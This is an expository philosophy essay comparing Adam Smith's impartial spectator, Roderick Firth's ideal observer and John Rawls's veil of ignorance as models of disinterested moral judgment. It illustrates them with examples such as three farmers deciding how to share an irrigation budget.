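# Disinterested Judgment as a Moral Ideal: The Impartial Spectator, the Ideal Observer and the Veil of Ignorance

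## What disinterested judgment is and why moral theories ask for it

Disinterested judgment is judgment by someone who has no attachment to any party in a case and nothing to gain or lose from its outcome, such as money, a job or a good name. Several moral philosophers treat it as an ideal, holding that the right verdict on an action, or the right set of rules for a society, is the one such a judge would reach. The best-known versions of this view come from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith in 1759 and two Americans, Roderick Firth in 1952 and John Rawls in 1971.

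An ordinary case shows the problem they had in mind. The residents of a block of flats must decide whether the common fund should pay for a new roof, and they leave the decision to their chair, who lives on the top floor, under the leak. She may be honest, but she sees the stain on her ceiling every morning, while the ground-floor tenants' share of the bill is only a figure on paper to her. She soon concludes that everyone should pay because the roof protects everyone. That principle is reasonable, but it also suits her, and she might well have found a different one if she lived on the ground floor. Even if she is right, her neighbours cannot tell whether she was persuaded by the reasons or by her own interest in fixing the leak.

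Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), attributed this kind of distortion to a person's point of view. He wrote that we cannot judge our own feelings and motives until we step away from "our own natural station" and view them as other people would. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, a teaching aid to the book, highlights his comparison between the prospect of losing a little finger tomorrow and the news of a terrible earthquake on the other side of the world. The finger upsets a person more, though hardly anyone would argue that losing it is worse than the earthquake.

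Moral language gives another reason to want a judge with no stake in the matter. Smith's friend David Hume observed in 1751 that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks the language of self-love and expresses a feeling peculiar to himself. If he calls the same person vicious, he expects his hearers to agree, so he has to set aside his private situation and take a point of view he shares with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes the passage but points out that expecting agreement does little to secure impartiality, since a convinced elitist may sincerely expect everyone to agree that the powerful have special rights.

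Later philosophers therefore described the judge more precisely, usually by starting from the ways people judge badly. People hold false beliefs, lack crucial information, favour themselves or contradict themselves, so the theorist imagines an observer without those faults (Kawall 2013). The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that such a theory also fits how people already behave, since they seek advice from informed and impartial people when a moral decision is hard, and drop their own opinions once they see self-interest behind them.

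Common-sense morality requires impartiality mainly of people in certain roles, such as judges, umpires and journalists, and of anyone assessing the rules themselves. Parents, by contrast, are expected to favour their children, and friends to be loyal.

### Four requirements that are easy to run together

When people praise a judge as "objective" or "neutral", they may mean any of four things. A disinterested judge has no stake or attachment, although everyday English often uses the word to mean "indifferent". A dispassionate judge is free of emotions, such as anger or fear, that would distort the judgment. An impartial judge gives each party's interests the weight they are due, whoever the party is. A judge with what philosophers often call sympathetic imagination can understand each party's possible losses vividly enough for them to affect the verdict.

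A disinterested judge has no personal stake in the outcome, but may still be bored or angry. A referee at a school football match is disinterested if he has no child on the pitch and no money on the result, even if he is so bored that he cares no more about a late tackle that ends a girl's season than about a foul throw. A juror who has never met the defendant or the victim is also disinterested, though she may be shaking with anger after an hour of looking at photographs. An heir who divides his mother's estate does have a stake, and he can be entirely calm while arranging to get the house for himself.

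A mother whose son has just lost his place in the school orchestra to another child knows exactly what the place meant to him. She is still the wrong person to rule on the audition, because his disappointment counts for more with her than the other child's joy. But the closeness that biases her can also give her knowledge. The feminist philosopher Margaret Urban Walker complained that articles on moral philosophy seldom picture the person deliberating as a close friend, a loving parent or a perceptive adviser, even though such people can often learn what an outsider would miss. Kawall (2006) quotes her in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* and accepts the point, saying that a defender of an ideal observer has every reason to use what such people know.

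A person can also be impartial among people she is attached to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She loves all five and can be impartial among them in the care she gives, while preferring them to other people's children. She can also be impartial among the job candidates, but there impartiality means ranking by merit, which would be the wrong way to divide care among her children. For this reason, the philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality only relative to a group and a respect: a person is impartial towards a group in a given respect if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group they benefit or harm.

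Gert's definition is purely formal, so a coin toss can satisfy it. Suppose a father has promised an heirloom to his son Phil several times and then tosses a coin to decide between Phil and his brother Bill. The toss favours neither son, but it wrongs Phil because it ignores the promise. Moral impartiality has to mean more than the absence of favouritism, which is why the definition above refers to the weight that interests are due. Giving interests their due weight does not mean treating everyone identically. A court that gave every defendant a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would treat them all alike but would be unjust to the innocent.

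Due weight determines how much a judge should count a loss of a given size, but the judge must still find out how large the loss is. An arbitrator may give two families' claims to a strip of land equal consideration and still go badly wrong because she mistakes one family's burial ground for pasture. Her mistake comes from not knowing what the land means to that family, so better motives would not prevent it.

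Understanding a feeling is also different from sharing it. Gilbert Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, gives the example of a man who is extremely upset about a scratched knee. A bystander can see how upset he is without sympathizing, because a scratch does not warrant such agitation. Harman takes this idea from Smith, for whom sympathy meant sharing a feeling by imagining oneself in the other person's situation. Sympathy in this sense applied to joy and resentment as much as to sorrow.

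### Three devices with three jobs

Smith was professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow when his book appeared. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith*, he wanted to describe the natural principles that govern morality and how people come to know them. He proposed an impartial spectator, an imagined bystander who is informed and unconnected to the parties. Whether this spectator shares a person's feelings sets the moral standard for those feelings and for the conduct that springs from them. Smith wrote that a person who examines his own conduct divides himself into two, the judge and the agent being judged. A man can use the spectator's view to judge, for example, whether he resents an insult more than it deserves.

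Firth introduced his ideal observer in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" to explain what moral words mean. The observer is a hypothetical being who knows all the nonmoral facts, and to call an act right is to say, roughly, that such a being would approve of it. Harman compares such theories to a familiar account of colour, on which an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light, even when it looks orange under a yellow lamp. An act can be wrong even if no ideal observer exists, just as an object can be red when nobody is there to see it in good light.

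In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls proposed a procedure for choosing principles of justice. He imagined an "original position" in which the parties agree on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. The principles apply to basic institutions such as the constitution, the courts and the property system. Rawls did not try to derive the whole of morality from them.

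The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the need for the veil by comparing Rawls's approach with John Locke's social contract. Locke's parties know their own sex and wealth, and he thought most of them could rationally give up their equal political rights in return for the benefits of political society. The result is a state where only men with ample property can vote. Rawls blamed the conditions of the bargain, since people who know how strong their position is can use it to extract better terms from the weak. The entry also notes that Rawls represents the moral point of view as an agreement among the members of a society, whereas Smith represents it as the judgment of a single spectator.

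Because these theories differ in purpose, they are vulnerable to different objections. Critics often object that no human being could occupy the standpoint of Firth's all-knowing observer. Kawall replies that the theory is an account of what rightness is and does not require anyone to deliberate as if they were omniscient. Smith could not give that reply, because he was describing what he believed people do whenever they consult their consciences. If they could not do it, his account would be false. Against Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls answered that the original position is a thought experiment for working out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to. If so, a critic does better to ask whether the conditions of the choice capture those convictions.

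Of the three theories, Smith's and Firth's can fairly be summed up as telling people to imagine themselves in one another's position, though Firth's is a more complicated case. Smith's spectator imagines being in the agent's circumstances and compares the reaction he would have with the reaction he sees. Firth's observer is disinterested and also dispassionate in an extreme sense, "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all", but it must also be omnipercipient, which means that it imagines all the relevant facts and consequences as vividly as if it were perceiving them.

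Rawls's parties pursue their own aims and take no interest in one another's, an assumption that Rawls called mutual disinterest. Despite the term, they are not disinterested in the sense defined above, because they have a large stake in the principles they choose. But they cannot tell which principles would favour them. Rawls relies on this ignorance to make their choice impartial, whereas Smith and Firth rely on the judge's lack of any stake. Readers of Rawls disagree about whether ignorance can do this without imagination. On one reading, the parties need only general facts about society and about what almost anyone would want. On another, a party who may turn out to be anybody has to imagine what each person's life would be like.

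### Three farmers and an irrigation budget

A small example lets us compare the three devices on the same facts. Three farmers share an irrigation budget that will pay for one of two plans. The figures are the harvests each farmer can expect.

| | First farmer | Second farmer | Third farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Plan B | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The others ask the first farmer to decide. Her stake is the difference between 12 and 7. A vote would not remove the difficulty, because the second farmer also does better under Plan A and the two of them would outvote the third.

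To decide fairly, she has to stop her own five units from counting for more because they are hers, and set aside any past quarrel with the third farmer. She must give his four units the weight they are due. She also has to find out what those units mean to him, because the table does not show whether a harvest of 2 means a thin winter or the sale of the farm. She might set aside her biases but fail to learn his circumstances, or know them intimately and still choose Plan A for her own sake.

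The farmers might prefer to let an outsider decide, and that outsider could now be an AI system. Such a system has no harvest, family or career of its own, so it may seem to be the judge these theories describe, but critics answer that it cannot grasp what a lost harvest means. The political theorist Iris Marion Young raised a similar doubt about human judges in 1990, arguing that nobody can fully adopt the point of view of a person in a different social position (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

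## Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Smith had started from much the same difficulty as Young. He wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (Part I, section i, chapter 1) that we cannot perceive what another person feels through our senses. If our brother is on the rack while we are at ease, we can form some idea of his suffering only by imagining what we would feel in his place, and the resulting feeling is weaker than his. Smith nevertheless based his account of moral approval on this imperfect substitute, first explaining how people judge one another and then how they judge themselves.

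### From imagining to approving

In Part I, section i, chapter 3, Smith wrote that when we approve of someone's passions as fitting, we are only observing that we "entirely sympathize with them". Suppose a man is furious because his manager has given the project he spent two years on to somebody else. A colleague imagines being in his situation and feels some anger too. If her anger roughly matches his, she approves of his. If he kicks a door off its hinges, she cannot share that much anger, and she disapproves. Smith called this a judgment of propriety, meaning that it concerns whether a feeling is in proportion to its cause. He thought we judge opinions the same way. If the arguments that convince you also convince me, I cannot help approving of your conviction.

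One difficulty is that people often approve of feelings they do not share. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and someone tells us that his father has just died. We approve of his grief at once, though we may be busy and feel hardly anything. Smith replied that we know from experience that we would sympathize if we took the time to picture the loss, and that our approval rests on this "conditional sympathy". He thereby concedes that a person can judge correctly by a general rule while feeling nothing at the time, provided that earlier sympathy supplied the rule.

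Hume also objected that approval is always pleasant, whereas sharing someone's grief is painful, so approval cannot simply be the shared feeling. According to Sayre-McCord's *Sentiments and Spectators*, Smith adjusted his account in response. He distinguished the feeling the spectator shares, which may be painful, from her pleasure in noticing that it matches the other person's, and he identified approval with that pleasure.

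Both the spectator and the sufferer want their feelings to match, so both make an effort. Smith wrote in chapter 4 of the same section that the spectator tries to take in every small circumstance of the case. The sufferer knows that the spectator never quite forgets her own safety, so he lowers his passion to a level she can share. Their feelings never become identical, but they can harmonize, and Smith thought that was enough for social life. He noticed that people in distress compose themselves more in front of an acquaintance than a friend, and still more in front of strangers. He traced compassion and the other gentle virtues to the spectator's effort, and self-command to the sufferer's.

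### Why sympathy follows the situation

Smith held that sympathy arises less from the sight of a passion than from the situation that causes it. It therefore differs from emotional contagion, as when one person's laughter sets off another's. He granted that a smile or a sorrowful face can affect us at once. But we tend to turn against a furious man when we do not know what provoked him, because we can picture the danger to the people he is shouting at but not what they did to him. Even with grief, our sympathy stays slight until we know what happened.

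Smith's best evidence comes from cases in which the spectator feels something that the other person does not. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, unaware of any misfortune, while onlookers pity him deeply. Their pity comes from imagining how they would feel in his state if they could still regard it with their present reason, not from copying his feeling. Smith admitted that this combination may be impossible. We also pity the dead for losing sunlight and company, for lying in a cold grave and for fading from their friends' memories, though none of this can trouble them. According to Smith, we lodge "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies" and imagine what we should feel there.

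The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes Smith's sympathy as opening a gap between the spectator's feeling and the other person's, and argues that this gap makes sense of the idea of a feeling that suits a situation. If sympathy just reproduced the other person's feeling, the spectator would have nothing of her own to compare it with. The gap also allows a spectator to resent a wrong on behalf of someone who no longer can. Sayre-McCord quotes a passage from Part II, section i, chapter 2, about a man killed in a fight: we feel the resentment that he would feel if his body were still conscious.

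For the same reason, a spectator's sympathetic feeling is poor evidence of what the other person is going through. A woman with advanced dementia might enjoy every afternoon in the garden of her care home. A nephew who imagines himself in her place may feel only horror, and if he acts on it he may move her away from the one thing she likes. But his horror might also alert him to an indignity she has stopped noticing, such as staff mocking her. Smith's account explains his horror in both cases but gives him no rule for deciding when to trust it.

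A spectator's approval depends on whether she comes to share a person's feeling when she imagines their situation, not on whether she predicts she would react the same way. She may admit that she too would have panicked in a burning theatre, but if she imagines the scene and does not come to share the panic, she understands it without approving of it. Sayre-McCord, who draws this distinction on Smith's behalf, concedes that it is puzzling how a person can put herself in someone's place and yet feel differently from how she believes she would feel there.

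### How people learn to judge themselves

To apply this method to himself, a person needs a viewpoint outside himself. In Part III, chapter 1, Smith imagined a human being who grows up entirely alone, and argued that he could no more think about the propriety of his own feelings than about the beauty of his own face. In society, other people serve as his mirror, since their expressions show when they can and cannot enter into his feelings. He already judges them, and when he discovers that they judge him just as freely, he becomes anxious about how he looks to them and starts trying to see his conduct as they would.

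Real onlookers, however, are often bad judges. Some do not know what a person did or why, and others gain or lose by it. Smith observed in Part III, chapter 2, that a man takes little pleasure in praise for something he did not do, much as a woman who wears makeup can take little pride in compliments on her complexion. People therefore come to want praiseworthiness as well as praise. They want to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. To find out whether they do, they imagine the impartial spectator, who is well-informed and unbiased. Smith called this spectator "the man within the breast", and the actual onlookers "the man without".

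The man within does not know everything. Sayre-McCord points out that Smith required him to understand the particular people, their circumstances and their intentions, but not the long-term effects of an action or all the nonmoral facts. Firth nevertheless did much to persuade later readers that Smith's spectator was an ideal observer. The spectator is disinterested, but he is not dispassionate in Firth's extreme sense, since he judges by what he feels.

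The imagined spectator's judgment can also weaken under public pressure. Smith wrote that when everyone around an innocent man condemns him, the spectator seems to acquit him only "with fear and hesitation". His example was Jean Calas, an innocent man executed on the wheel at Toulouse for the supposed murder of his son. Smith thought the only effective consolation for a man in that position was an appeal to God, who sees the truth.

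### The earthquake and the little finger

In Part III, chapter 3, Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up the whole empire of China and that the news reaches a humane man in Europe with no connection to the place. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps speculates about the effect on trade, and then goes back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he snores soundly over the ruin of a hundred million people he has never seen.

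Smith then asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answered that the thought would horrify the man. He would choose to lose the finger, even though he feels more strongly about it than about their lives. Smith attributed this difference between feeling and choice to conscience, because he considered benevolence too feeble to overcome self-love. Through conscience, the man recognises that he is only one person among many, and that others would rightly resent him if he put himself so far ahead of them.

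Smith compared this correction with the way we judge size. From his desk, a vast landscape of woods and mountains seemed no bigger than the small window he wrote by. Experience had taught him to allow for distance, so he knew the mountains were large even though they still looked small. Similarly, the European can know that his finger matters less than the people of China without picturing the disaster or feeling any differently. Smith had little patience with moralists who wanted everyone to grieve continually for distant strangers, because he thought such grief was artificial and did nothing to help them.

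The example therefore shows that a person can sometimes avoid favouring himself without vividly grasping what other people stand to lose. But it is an easy case. Someone who has to choose between one stranger's livelihood and another stranger's home learns very little from being reminded that he is one of the multitude.

Conscience also forbids some acts that would produce a net gain. Smith wrote that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the theft would benefit the poor man much more than it would hurt the rich one.

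### Hume's general point of view and Harman's two questions

Hume's spectator has more reason to count gains and losses. Hume compared people to strings wound to the same tension, so that a movement in one passes to the rest. As Harman explains Hume's view, thinking of someone in pain is itself painful, and thinking of someone pleased is itself pleasant. This sympathy is stronger towards people close to us, so Hume asked us to correct it by taking a "steady and general point of view". In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he gave the example of a diligent servant, who may win more of our affection than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, though we do not therefore call the servant's character more praiseworthy.

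Hume's spectator, taking the general point of view, has no interests of her own at stake, so only the pleasure or pain of others moves her, and she favours whatever tends to make people happier. Harman adds that, because one idea calls up another, when she considers an act she thinks of the typical effects of acts of that sort. This pushes Hume towards rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right to the extent that acts of its sort tend to increase happiness. Smith's spectator, by contrast, can refuse to share a real pleasure. If a shopkeeper is overjoyed that his rival's child is ill, she does not have to count his joy as a good at all.

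In his lecture, Harman asks of any such theory why an agent should care what a spectator thinks, and why a spectator should care what an agent does. A person who keeps a promise to win approval seems too concerned with appearances to have a moral motive. Francis Hutcheson, who taught Smith, avoided this problem by making benevolence both the agent's motive and the source of the spectator's approval. Harman objects that general benevolence is weak, while most people's aversion to killing or stealing is strong. Hume added self-interest as a motive, since nobody wants to deal with a cheat. Self-interest is strong enough, but it resembles the motive of Kant's shopkeeper, who gives children the correct change because cheating them would be bad for business.

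In Harman's reconstruction of Smith's answer, a child restrains its reactions to keep its parents' sympathy and gets into the habit of looking at itself through their eyes. The habit continues even when the parents are absent. Harman had once objected that this merely replaces the approval of real people with that of an imaginary one. In the lecture he withdrew the objection, because the inner judge is the agent himself, looking at his conduct from a particular perspective. Someone who regularly looks at cheating from that perspective ends up not wanting to cheat.

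This seems to explain correctly how a concern for appearances can turn into something better. Smith also claimed that nature gives people a desire to be what ought to be approved of, but this helps him less. As Harman notices, on Smith's own theory "what ought to be approved of" means whatever impartial spectators would approve of. The desire is therefore still one to satisfy spectators, and Smith's argument has to depend on the story about the child.

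In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether good actions are good because the gods love them, or whether the gods love them because they are good. The same question applies to the impartial spectator. If her approval is what makes an act right, it would be circular for her to approve of the act because it is right. Smith's spectator avoids this circle because she approves when she can enter into the agent's motives, which does not require her to judge first whether the act is right. However, her verdict then depends on whatever has formed her ability to enter into motives. Harman thought Smith's spectator theory better than Hutcheson's or Hume's but could not decide between it and a theory that starts from the agent's own reasons.

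### The irrigation budget before Smith's spectator

Plan A gives the three farmers 24 units in total, and Plan B gives them 20. A judge who adds up harvests will choose Plan A. Smith's spectator instead considers whether she could share the resentment of the third farmer, who would get 2 units under Plan A. Sayre-McCord quotes Smith's condition, from Part II, section i, chapter 4, that we can adopt a sufferer's resentment only if we disapprove of the motives of the person who caused his loss. The third farmer's small harvest therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself.

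If the first farmer drew up Plan A to deprive her neighbour of water until he sold her his land, a bystander who imagines the neighbour's position will share his anger. If instead the three farmers agreed years ago to take turns, and the neighbour had the best of the water last season, the bystander can understand his disappointment but cannot resent the others for taking their turn. The harvests are the same in both cases, but the bystander's verdict changes with the history of the plan.

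The spectator would also want to know what the third farmer harvests now. If he gets 6 units and Plan A would cut them to 2, the others would be enriching themselves by injuring him, as the poor thief does. If he already gets only 2, Plan A fails to help him, which is a lesser complaint. The spectator must also consider the first farmer's feelings about Plan B. If the others promised the first farmer Plan A and she bought seed because of that promise, a bystander might share her resentment. Where the spectator does share the third farmer's anger, she shares it only up to a point. She might go along with an angry speech at the next meeting but not with his smashing the sluice gate.

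She imagines herself in each farmer's situation separately, so Rawls's charge that spectator theories merge many persons into one does not obviously apply to her. Sayre-McCord cites Smith's remark, from Part II, section ii, chapter 3, that our regard for a multitude is made up of the particular regards we feel for the individuals in it.

If the first farmer was spiteful but also had a sound engineering reason for her route, it is much harder to say what the spectator would feel. Critics have long complained that Smith gives no procedure for finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would have dismissed the complaint, because he thought moral philosophy could refine ordinary judgment but should not try to replace it. That view is reasonable, but it does not help the three farmers, who need a decision before planting season.

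### Local prejudice and Sen's distant spectators

Suppose the third farmer is a tenant, and everyone in the valley takes it for granted that tenants come last for water. A bystander from the next village has nothing to gain from either plan, yet she may find his resentment presumptuous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses this objection. People form the imagined spectator while trying to match their feelings to those of their actual neighbours, so if contempt for poor people, black people or gay people pervades a society, many of its members will form a spectator who shares it.

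Harman explains that convention shapes the spectator's standard because, when the spectator imagines herself in the agent's circumstances, she imagines reacting as she has learned to react, in a way that other spectators could accept. Smith accepted some of these influences, and Sayre-McCord shows that he defended the effects of fortune, fashion and rank as useful. One such effect of fortune is that we punish murder more severely than an attempt that fails only by luck. But Smith also worried that people admire the rich and despise the poor. In Part V, chapter 2, he condemned the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted infants and complained that custom had misled even the philosophers.

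The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen nevertheless found a remedy for parochialism in Smith. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he distinguished closed impartiality, which consults only members of the group whose arrangements are being judged, from open impartiality, which also consults outsiders. He classed Rawls's original position as closed because its parties all belong to one society and may keep their shared prejudices while giving up their private interests. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) disputes this and argues that Rawls's theory leaves ample room for open impartiality. Sen based his model on Smith's statement that we try to examine our conduct as "any other fair and impartial spectator" would, and he read "any other" as including people from distant societies.

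For the farmers, this would mean asking people from a valley where tenants and owners take equal turns. Their surprise might be enough to show that the local rule is a choice. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) explain in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account* that Sen wanted real spectators with identities of their own, whose views people could compare with their own, and that he thought a group could agree to remove a plain injustice without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be.

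Many commentators reply that this is not Smith's impartial spectator, and Bréban and Gilardone agree. Smith described an imagined figure whom a person consults about his own conduct, whereas Sen describes actual people debating in public. Sen's debaters are closer to the man without, whose ignorance and partiality led Smith to imagine a better judge. Bréban and Gilardone do not fault Sen for this, since he was building his own theory and said he was extending Smith's idea. But they think he left out something he needed. The political scientist Ian Shapiro had asked why listening to outsiders should make anybody more impartial, and they suggest that Smith's account of sympathy could supply the answer, because it explains how the man without comes to influence the man within.

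Smith's text gives some support to both sides. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* finds a range of spectators in it, from a biased neighbour who overhears a quarrel but could not usefully judge events in a foreign country, to a godlike figure who cares for all humankind. It remains unclear how someone who starts with the neighbour's view can move beyond it. The Greek practice of abandoning infants illustrates the problem. The Greeks had consciences too, but by Smith's own account custom had misled them. Smith, writing two thousand years later, could see what was wrong with the practice, which suggests that distance helps.

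Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, defends Smith by pointing out that people also socialize with outsiders, which lets them revise the judgments their own society taught them. The defence is plausible, but it makes a person's impartiality depend on whom she happens to meet. Sayre-McCord finds a way to revise those judgments that doesn't require contact with outsiders. In Part VII, section iii, chapter 3, Smith imagined a man cheering an unjust execution ordered by a tyrant, and remarked that we would call the man's approval itself vicious. People can therefore judge their moral standards by those same standards and find them deficient. Sayre-McCord adds that a standard which passes its own test may still be wrong, so a sufficiently consistent prejudice could survive that test.

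Better information might do more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that Smith expected well-off people to judge the poor more favourably once they knew more about how the poor lived, and that he may have hoped for something similar with slavery. The bystander who thinks the tenant presumptuous may never have asked what the tenant's family eats in February after a harvest of 2.

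## Roderick Firth's ideal observer

Firth's ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact, such as what a tenant's family eats in February. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth analyzed "X is right" as meaning that any ideal observer would react to X in a certain way under certain conditions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gives a feeling of approval as an example of such a reaction.

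Firth called the analysis absolutist, meaning that it contains no expression, such as "I like", whose meaning changes with the speaker. Suppose the first farmer says Plan A is right and the third says it is wrong. If "right" meant "I approve of it", both could be telling the truth. On Firth's analysis they are making claims about the same observers, so they cannot both be correct. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can therefore explain how people genuinely disagree about morality, even though it defines moral words by somebody's reactions. Firth's analysis is also dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an ideal observer would react, whether or not one exists.

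### How Firth arrived at six properties

Firth looked at the reasons people give for distrusting a moral judgment, including their own. A councillor might withdraw from a planning case because she has not read the flood report, is the applicant's sister-in-law, or is still furious with him. To remove such defects, Firth made his observer omniscient about nonmoral facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

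Firth made the ideal observer omniscient to remove ignorance. The councillor needs only the flood report, but Firth thought he could not require only the relevant facts without arguing in a circle. On his theory, a fact is relevant to whether an act is right if knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so he could not use relevance to define the observer. He also had to leave out moral facts, because an observer who already knew that the act was wrong could not help to explain what "wrong" means.

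Brandt proposed a way to pick out the relevant facts. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) describes it as starting with an observer who has no beliefs and adding true ones. Any fact that changes the observer's reaction is relevant. Firth objected that the result depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the observer knows that a man and a woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else does not change the observer's reaction, so his broken promise appears irrelevant.

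Campbell tries to save the proposal by adding and removing the facts in every possible order. In his example, a husband gives his wife lilies, which make her smile because he cares about her and laugh because they remind her of a funny occasion. If the observer forgets the smile first, the laugh may still be enough to make it favour the gift, so the smile seems irrelevant. If it forgets the laugh first, then forgetting the smile changes its reaction. Campbell counts a fact as relevant if removing it makes a difference in at least one order. Nobody could carry out this procedure for all the facts, but Campbell only needs to show that relevance can be defined without circularity. Even if he succeeds, the definition does not tell anyone in advance which facts matter.

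The second property, omnipercipience, rules out failures of imagination. Suppose 10,000 people in a district are hungry. One observer knows the figure, every name and every missed meal. Another knows all this and also imagines, as vividly as if she were perceiving it, what it is like to put a hungry child to bed. Firth granted that this power was closely related to omniscience, and Campbell treats it as a way to gain one kind of knowledge. But a person can have complete records of a famine without any vivid idea of hunger, so it makes sense to list the two requirements separately.

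In a passage that Campbell quotes, Firth wrote that we sometimes disqualify ourselves as judges because we cannot satisfactorily imagine some of the facts. He added that moralists had often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination, and that some had said we neglect strangers because we cannot imagine their joys and sorrows as vividly as those of our brothers and sisters. Smith's European could correct for distance through conscience and still sleep soundly after the earthquake. Firth's observer does not need this correction because it visualizes everything at the same time. Philosophers dispute whether one mind could do so.

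Campbell doubts that all this visualizing is useful. He distinguishes imagining a thing from imagining what it is like for someone to experience it, and only the second seems to him important to moral understanding. The observer gains little by picturing every rivet in the farmers' sluice gate. Imagining an experience also does not guarantee concern for the person who has it, since a vindictive observer could use the same power to find out how to hurt people.

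### Particular interests, emotions and what is left

Firth required the ideal observer to be disinterested, which rules out bias such as a brother-in-law's. His definition excludes only particular interests, whereas the everyday idea of disinterestedness excludes all interests. A particular interest is one that a person has only because of some property that cannot be defined without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". A father has a particular interest if he wants a girl to win a scholarship because she is his daughter, but not if he wants every child who needs a scholarship to get one. A disinterested observer may therefore want people in general to fare well, although the definition does not require it.

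Dispassionateness keeps emotions, such as the councillor's fury, from distorting judgment. In its most extreme form, the requirement removes every emotion, including compassion. Campbell quotes Firth as "not inclined to think that a man is necessarily a better moral judge" for having love and compassion. Firth thought these virtues are valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness closely related to them, and his observer already has both. A nurse who cares about her patients may notice that one of them is frightened. On Firth's view, her compassion would not make her a better judge than a colder person who also noticed the fear and imagined it as vividly.

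The consistency requirement excludes a school governor who votes on Monday to expel a pupil and decides on Thursday, having learned nothing new, that a warning would have been enough, but a governor who is always too harsh can still meet it.

The last property, being otherwise normal, means that the observer is like an average human being in every respect that Firth did not idealize. It rules out the oddities of an unusual judge and fills in the psychology that the other five properties leave unspecified. The three farmers' case shows that they leave a great deal unspecified.

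The observer knows how much grain each farmer has in store and who promised what to whom. It imagines what February would be like for the third farmer as vividly as it imagines the first farmer's disappointment, and it has no favourite. But Firth gave no rule for weighing the harvests. Suppose that in a move from Plan A to Plan B, the first farmer loses 5 units, the second loses 3, and the third gains 4. An observer that cares equally about every unit will prefer Plan A, because the total loss of 8 is greater than the gain of 4. An observer that counts each of the third farmer's units for more than twice as much as each of the others' will prefer Plan B.

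Omnipercipience could justify the extra weight. If those 4 units keep the third farmer's children fed, while the other two would spend their 8 on a second tractor, a normal being who imagines both would probably favour Plan B. The choice is harder if the first farmer needs her 5 units to pay for her mother's care. Some decent people would be moved most by whoever ends up worst off, and others by the total. The verdict depends on what a normal being would feel once fully informed, because Firth did not list equal consideration of everyone's interests among the six properties.

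Firth could reasonably answer that he was explaining what a word means. A jury can know what "guilty" means without knowing who committed the burglary. But disagreement among the ideal observers themselves would be a problem for his account.

### Could ideal observers disagree?

Normal people differ in upbringing and temperament, and omniscience might not remove every difference. One ideal observer might come from a valley where people regard taking turns as sacred, and another from a valley where need comes first. If the first would approve of Plan A and the second would disapprove, then ideal observers would not all approve of it, nor would they all disapprove. Plan A would then be neither right nor wrong, and anyone who had called it either would be mistaken.

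Brandt preferred a relativist version of the theory. According to Giubilini and Savulescu, he thought it would keep most of the merits of Firth's analysis, including its reliance on how a qualified judge would react. But under this version, two farmers who call different things "right" might be talking about different observers and so might not contradict each other, a result that Firth's absolutism avoids.

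A defender of Firth can reply that the analysis concerns meaning, and that people can mean something that turns out to be false. Villagers who called a neighbour a witch meant something by it, although there were no witches. If ideal observers would disagree about Plan A, the farmers are wrong to call it right, but that does not show that Firth misunderstood the word "right". This reply is sound, but it would be much less comforting if ideal observers disagreed about nearly everything.

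In 1984, Thomas Carson suggested that if all ideal observers would share attitudes on only some moral issues, the theory supports a view between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*). For example, they might all condemn torture for fun but disagree about an irrigation budget. Charles Taliaferro defended the theory against Carson's doubts, and Carson replied in "Could Ideal Observers Disagree?"

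Omnipercipience gives some reason to expect ideal observers to agree, because many quarrels arise when each side pictures its own losses more clearly than the other's. It seems less likely to settle whether a farmer who got the best share of the water last season has a weaker claim this season, since two observers could imagine everybody's situation perfectly and still feel differently about that.

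### An observer nobody has met

Jonathan Harrison published a commentary on Firth's article in 1956, raising fourteen concerns. One of them, which Giubilini and Savulescu quote, was that "nothing answers to the description of an ideal observer". This would hardly have surprised Firth, who wrote that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God" and whose analysis needs only a hypothetical observer.

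That answers the objection as long as an ideal observer is possible. If no being could have all six properties at once, it is unclear what would make a claim about its reactions true. Harrison suggested that we should be concerned with ideal reactions instead of ideal observers. This might be less demanding, because a particular reaction could be informed and undistorted even if nobody was omniscient. Giubilini and Savulescu respond to the objection differently, proposing an artificial adviser that would bring people closer to Firth's ideal.

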